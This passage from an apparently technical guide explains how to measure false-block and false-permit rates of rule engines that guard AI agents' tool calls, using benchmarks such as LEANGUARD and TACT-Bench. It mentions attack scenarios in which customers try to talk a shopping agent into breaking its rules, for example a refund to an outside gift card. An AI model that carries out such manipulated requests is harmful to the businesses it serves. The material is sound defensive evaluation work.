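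For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted 45 rules for τ²-bench, and people reviewed and corrected them. Two of the final rules are still stricter than the benchmark's written policy. *LEANGUARD* counts the calls these two rules block separately from the denials the policy requires.

### Fresh translations of the airline policy

Palumbo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether good results with carefully prepared rules carry over to new translations. A model translated the airline policy from scratch five times. It revised each translation using recordings from ten tasks until the rules agreed with a language-model judge on every recorded decision. The researchers then tested the translations on three other tasks, with five attempts at each.

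The agent succeeded in all 15 attempts under the manually written policy. Under the five translations, it succeeded in 15, 15, 14, 13 and 10 attempts, an average of 89%. Five translations from an earlier version of the process averaged 85%, and the worst of all ten had a success rate of 53%. The researchers don't report how the agent performed on these three tasks without any rules, so it isn't clear whether even the worst translation was better than none.

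An organisation that translates its policy once and uses the result faces a large risk that the average does not show. It could get rules that work perfectly or rules that make the agent fail a third of these tasks, and both would have passed the same checks.

False blocks caused seven of the eight failures among the five main translations, all on a single task. The written policy requires an approved reason only from customers who rely on travel insurance to cancel, so those with a business-class ticket, for example, don't need one. Some translations required a reason for every cancellation or required the customer's latest message to contain the confirmation. The manual policy didn't recognise the customer's wording of the reason either, but it allowed the cancellation because the customer qualified in another way.

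The recordings used to revise the translations included only three attempts to cancel a booking. The judge labeled all three as violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched the judge's labels.

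## How to measure the false-block rate

To measure both kinds of error, a team needs examples of allowed actions as well as forbidden ones. It can then calculate two rates:

- false-block rate = allowed actions that the engine denies ÷ all allowed actions
- false-permit rate = forbidden actions that the engine allows ÷ all forbidden actions

Here "allowed" and "forbidden" refer to the written policy, so people have to read it and decide.

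### Sampling and labelling

A team can start with a random sample of the tool calls its agent attempts, including those the engine denied. For each call, the labeller needs the call itself, the conversation up to that point and the records the engine had access to. Without those records, the labeller will make mistakes. When a language model judged the runs under *LEANGUARD*, it flagged 18 activations of mobile roaming that the engine had correctly allowed because the customer's line was abroad.

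Agents often repeat a denied call. In one of the *LEANGUARD* tests, a small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 distinct actions, so the team should count each distinct action once.

A sample of attempted calls can also miss the worst false blocks. According to AWS, when an agent requests the list of tools from AgentCore, the gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always deny. If a translator accidentally bans all refunds, the refund tool won't be on the list, so the agent never attempts a refund. The team should also compare the list of visible tools with the policy.

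Two people then label each action as allowed, forbidden or unclear, based on the situation at the time of the call. They work separately and judge from the written policy, without seeing the formal rules or the engine's verdict, because someone who knows that the engine denied a call may look for a reason to agree. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), a study of how agents explain their refusals, offers weak evidence of this effect. An annotator who could see a model's labels agreed with all 30 of them, while an annotator who could not see the labels agreed with 93.8% in a separate batch. The batches contained different cases, so blinding may not explain the whole gap.

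If the labellers disagree or choose "unclear", the team records the action as ambiguous and reports it separately. Suppose the team records 900 actions as allowed and 40 as ambiguous, and the engine blocks 18 of the allowed actions and 12 of the ambiguous ones. The false-block rate is 2.0% without the ambiguous actions and 3.2% if the policy's owner decides that all 40 are allowed.

### Tracing false blocks to rules

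For each false block, the team checks which forbid rules matched. To test whether one of them was the only cause, the team removes it and runs the call again. If no forbid rule matched, a permit rule is missing or too narrow. Mondl and colleagues list how often each of their rules fired. Adding a column for the labellers' verdicts to such a list would give the number of false blocks per rule.

The count of false blocks should also be separate for each tool that a rule covers. Yu and colleagues compiled a telecom policy that tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler reversed the clause and banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. In recorded runs where the agent had completed its task, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. It applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, and there it would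 have refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful check along with the faulty one.

Tracing also shows how many calls a deliberately strict rule blocks. The two *LEANGUARD* rules that go beyond the written policy account on their own for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls.

How to fix a false positive depends on its cause. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), 15 runs were false positives because the user had authorised a recipient only in free text, which the system's list of approved recipients didn't use. Fixing those requires new data. Another seven came from ambiguous policies, which the organisation has to rewrite. For example, one rule told the agent to change strategy after more than three identical calls, to stop it getting stuck in a loop, but the rule also flagged an agent that was rereading a list of labels as it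 added to them.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 20 of them forbidden. The engine catches 95% of the forbidden actions and wrongly blocks 5% of the allowed ones.

| | Engine blocks | Engine allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden (20)** | 19 | 1 |
| **Allowed (980)** | 49 | 931 |

Of the 68 blocks, 49 (72%) are false, even though both error rates are only 5%, because allowed actions outnumber forbidden ones 49 to 1. Correct blocks would outnumber false ones only if the false-block rate fell below 1.9%.

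The same engine looks much better on a test set with many attacks. If 500 of the 1,000 actions were forbidden, it would make 475 correct blocks and 25 false ones, so 5% of its blocks would be wrong. The share of blocks that are wrong depends on the mix of allowed and forbidden actions, while the two error rates stay the same provided the allowed actions are of the same kind.

Because blocks are rare, the team can save work by labelling all 68 blocked calls and only a sample of the 932 calls that the engine allowed. It should shuffle the two groups together so that the labellers can't tell which calls were blocked. If the labellers find 49 false blocks and estimate from the sample that the policy allows nearly all of the 932 calls, the false-block rate is about 49 ÷ (49 + 932), or 5%. This method doesn't work for false permits, because a small sample would probably miss the only one.

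### Sample size

A sample without any false blocks doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent allowed actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a team tests n actions that the policy allows and none is blocked, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-block rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. A team therefore needs about 300 such actions without a false block to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

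Small tests reveal very little about the false-block rate. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a policy blocked none of 14 legitimate actions. Even if those actions had been a random sample of real work, the true rate could have been as high as 19%. But the researchers picked the actions themselves, and they state that the result isn't an estimate for a wider population.

If false blocks appear, the team should report a confidence interval with the rate. Five false blocks in 300 allowed actions is a rate of 1.7%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.7% to 3.8%.

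The same arithmetic applies to false permits, but forbidden actions are harder to collect. If they make up 2% of attempts, finding 300 requires sampling about 15,000 attempts, so most teams will have to sample traffic and also write their own attacks.

### Actions within the same task

The 3/*n* rule assumes that actions are independent. Actions in the same task share a user, a conversation and often a mistaken field, so one fault can block several of them. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict security settings, and five of 88 tasks accounted for half of all denied operations. Runs that hit the limits on outgoing network traffic averaged 10.5 denials each.

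A standard correction divides the number of actions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of actions per task, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all actions share the same result). Suppose a team sees no false blocks in 300 allowed actions from 30 tasks of ten actions each:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent actions | Approximate upper bound |
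|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The team can't estimate ρ from a sample with no false blocks, so the cautious choice is to count tasks instead of actions. If the sample has some false blocks, the team can calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculating the rate and repeating this many times.

Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *TACT-Bench* how much clustering can widen the margin of error. They tested whether customers could talk a shopping agent into breaking its rules, using 17 attack scenarios in nine versions each. The versions differed in details such as names and order numbers. Treating all 153 attacks as independent gave a margin of error of 7 to 8 percentage points on one agent's failure rate. Resampling whole scenarios gave a margin of about 18 points, which is what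 about 27 independent attacks would give.

### Legitimate actions at the edges

Random samples consist mostly of easy cases. To find rules that wrongly block harder ones, the team should also write test cases of legitimate actions for each exception, threshold and confirmation path in the policy, covering the kinds of translation error described earlier. Whoever writes the test cases should work from the policy without looking at the rules.

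One of AWS's examples gives Platinum customers a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, but makes an exception for limited-edition and seasonal products. These orders from a Platinum customer would test a translation of it:

| Order | Expected decision | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary items | Allow | "More than 50" in place of "at least 50" |
| 5,000 ordinary items | Allow | An invented upper limit |
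| 60 discontinued items | Allow | An exception that covers too many products |
| 60 ordinary items and one limited-edition item | Owner must decide | An unclear policy |

In the last case, AWS's Cedar rule would deny the discount on the whole order, because it checks whether the order contains any excluded product. The English sentence could equally mean that the discount applies to the other 60 items.

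Dates need the same care. Another of AWS's rules denies refunds more than 90 days after the order by checking whether the order date plus 90 days is earlier than the current time. Suppose the shop stores only the date, which the system reads as midnight. The limit for an order from 1 January is then midnight at the start of 1 April. A customer who asks for a refund at 10 a.m. that day is still on day 90, but the engine refuses.

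Each rule that requires confirmation should have several tests, because users confirm in many ways. A customer might write "yes", "go ahead" or "the second one, please", approve two bookings in one message, or confirm and then ask about something else. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline and retail tests, 85 of the 246 calls that the engine denied lacked some required information or confirmation.

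Hashemi Rad and colleagues suggest also creating tests by pairing every attack with a similar request that the policy allows. In one attack, a customer without the required approval asks for a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address. In the matching legitimate task, the customer asks for the refund on a gift card already registered to the account. A rule that bans all refunds to gift cards would stop the attack but also wrongly block the legitimate request.

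Ordinary uses of powerful tools also belong in the set. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard based on a trained model. In a manual review of the guard's 307 false positives, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

The team should report edge tests as a list of passes and failures and keep them out of the false-block rate, because edge tests over-represent difficult cases. ActPlane intervened wrongly 24% of the time on a set of borderline actions, which also over-represented difficult cases.

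### How recent benchmarks label benign actions

*TACT-Bench* has the most useful labels for measuring false blocks. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote 23 legitimate tasks and listed the calls needed to complete each one. A program then made more versions of the tasks by changing names, accounts and orders. When a guard blocks a call, the researchers count it as an error only if the call is on the task's list.

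They compared two guards on 1,242 legitimate conversations. The first used fixed checks written from the shop's policy, following the approach of Zwerdling and colleagues. It intervened in 32 conversations, and none of the calls it blocked was on the list. The second, modelled on *PolicyGuard*, used a language model to review each call. It blocked 374 calls, including 322 on the list. It later allowed 175 of those 322, once the agent had completed a step such as getting the customer's confirmation. Those early denials may have been correct, because the list doesn't record when a call becomes permissible. The guard never approved the other 147 calls, which were spread across 101 conversations. The agent failed its task in 100 of those conversations.

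The fixed checks made no false blocks in 1,242 conversations. If the conversations are independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-block rate is about 3/1,242, or 0.24%. But they come from only 23 original tasks, and if versions of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, the upper bound is closer to 12%.

Other evaluations label larger units than a tool call. For *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers independently classified 300 runs of a guarded coding agent and found that the guard had prevented the agent from doing some legitimate work in 55 of them. Uber's benchmark for *Persona Guardrail* (2026) labels messages as benign, adversarial or outside the agent's domain, and gives the rate of wrongly blocked benign messages for each agent. These methods measure harm to users, but they don't identify which rule caused it.

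Some published results don't include enough information to calculate a false-block rate. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested their guards on 100 labelled inputs and 100 labelled outputs for each of two applications. GPT-4o was right 68% to 73% of the time, but they don't separate its false blocks from its false permits. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment controls, every request came from an attack, and the researchers decline to estimate how often the controls would block legitimate payments.

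A false-block rate of zero can also mean the test was too easy. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no false rejections in 1,000 simulated trials, some of which involved unauthorised actions. The comparison systems had none either, including some that couldn't block anything. The researchers attribute the result to the clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions in the simulation, and expect false rejections in real use.

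### Replay, log-only deployment and live trials

A team can collect the engine's verdicts in three ways:

| Method | Actions | What follows a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past recordings | The recording continues unchanged |
| Log-only deployment | Current traffic | The action goes ahead |
| Live trial | Current traffic or simulated tasks | The agent has to react |

Replay takes few resources and puts no user at risk, so it is a sensible first step. Yu and colleagues use it to flag any rule that refuses at least 90% of the calls to a given tool in successful runs. That threshold caught the reversed payment rule, but it would miss a rule that refused half of all legitimate calls. A team with labelled actions can set a lower threshold and use the labels instead of task success.

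Log-only deployment uses current requests and data, which old recordings may not represent. AgentCore offers it for one rule or for the whole engine, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes. The service evaluates a log-only rule on every request, but the result doesn't affect the enforced decision. `LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests that the rule matched, and `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts those whose outcome would have changed if the rule had been active. AWS recommends observing the results before enforcing a rule, and suggests days or weeks of representative traffic for choosing a classifier's threshold.

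AWS describes a sustained count of zero flips as a sign that promoting the rule won't block current traffic. A count above zero doesn't show whether the blocks would be right or wrong, so the team still has to label a sample of them.

Testing rules in log-only mode can also miss how they interact, because AgentCore tests each one against the active rules but not against other log-only rules. Suppose a team adds a permit for refunds and a forbid for refunds on sale items, both log-only. With no active permit for refunds, the engine already denies them all, so the forbid never changes a decision. To test a complete translation, the team should make its rules active and set the whole engine to log-only. AgentCore then combines the rules as it would in real use and records the decision without enforcing it.

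In both replay and log-only deployment, only the first denial in each session is fully reliable, because the agent then continues as though the engine had allowed the action. Later verdicts may depend on events that enforcement would have prevented. Log-only mode also lets forbidden actions through, so a team should keep its existing protections active during the test.

Live trials show whether agents recover from a denial, but comparing completed tasks is a noisy way to find false blocks. With the largest model tested with *LEANGUARD*, the agent completed 43 tasks when denials came without an explanation but failed them when denials came with one. In 35 of those failures, the engine hadn't denied anything. Labelling the denied calls avoids this noise. False blocks in a live trial affect real users, so it makes sense to start with a small, random share of sessions.

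### Blocking, asking or logging

Once the team knows how often a rule is right, it can decide what should happen when the rule matches. Let *q* be the share of the rule's matches that are really forbidden, *P* the cost of a false permit, *B* the cost of a false block and *A* the cost of asking a person. If that person always decides correctly, the expected costs per match are

- log and allow: qP
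- block: (1 − q)B
- ask: A

Blocking is better than logging if (1 − *q*)*B* < *qP*. Asking is the best option if *A* is less than both (1 − *q*)*B* and *qP*.

Suppose one refund rule produced all 68 blocks in the earlier example, 19 of them correct. A forbidden refund costs the shop $200, a wrongly blocked one costs $15 in staff time and lost goodwill, and an employee's review costs $3. For the 68 matches, the totals are

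- log and allow: 19 × $200 = $3,800
- block: 49 × $15 = $735
- ask: 68 × $3 = $204

The shop should ask a person, which it can do by having the engine deny the call until an approval is on record. If each review cost more than about $10.80, blocking would be cheaper, even though 72% of the blocks are wrong. If a forbidden refund cost only $5, logging would be cheapest at $95. The best choice can therefore differ between rules with the same error rates.

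People also make mistakes, especially when they receive too many requests, and AWS warns of "approval fatigue". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) applied a guard that requests approval for risky actions to 1,209 recorded harmless runs. The guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. If the shop's employee became careless and approved 20% of the forbidden refunds, those mistakes would add an expected $760, bringing the total cost of asking to $964. The shop would then do better to block.

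A second model could review the flagged calls instead. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the reviewer released 23 of 73 harmless calls that the first check had flagged. When each release also authorised that step of the agent's plan, the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call fell from 32.9% to 26.3%. In another test, the reviewer released none of 242 harmful calls, so the upper bound on its rate of wrong releases is 1.6%. If each forbidden refund is $200, an error rate of 1.6% would add about $61 to the shop's costs, far less than the careless employee would.
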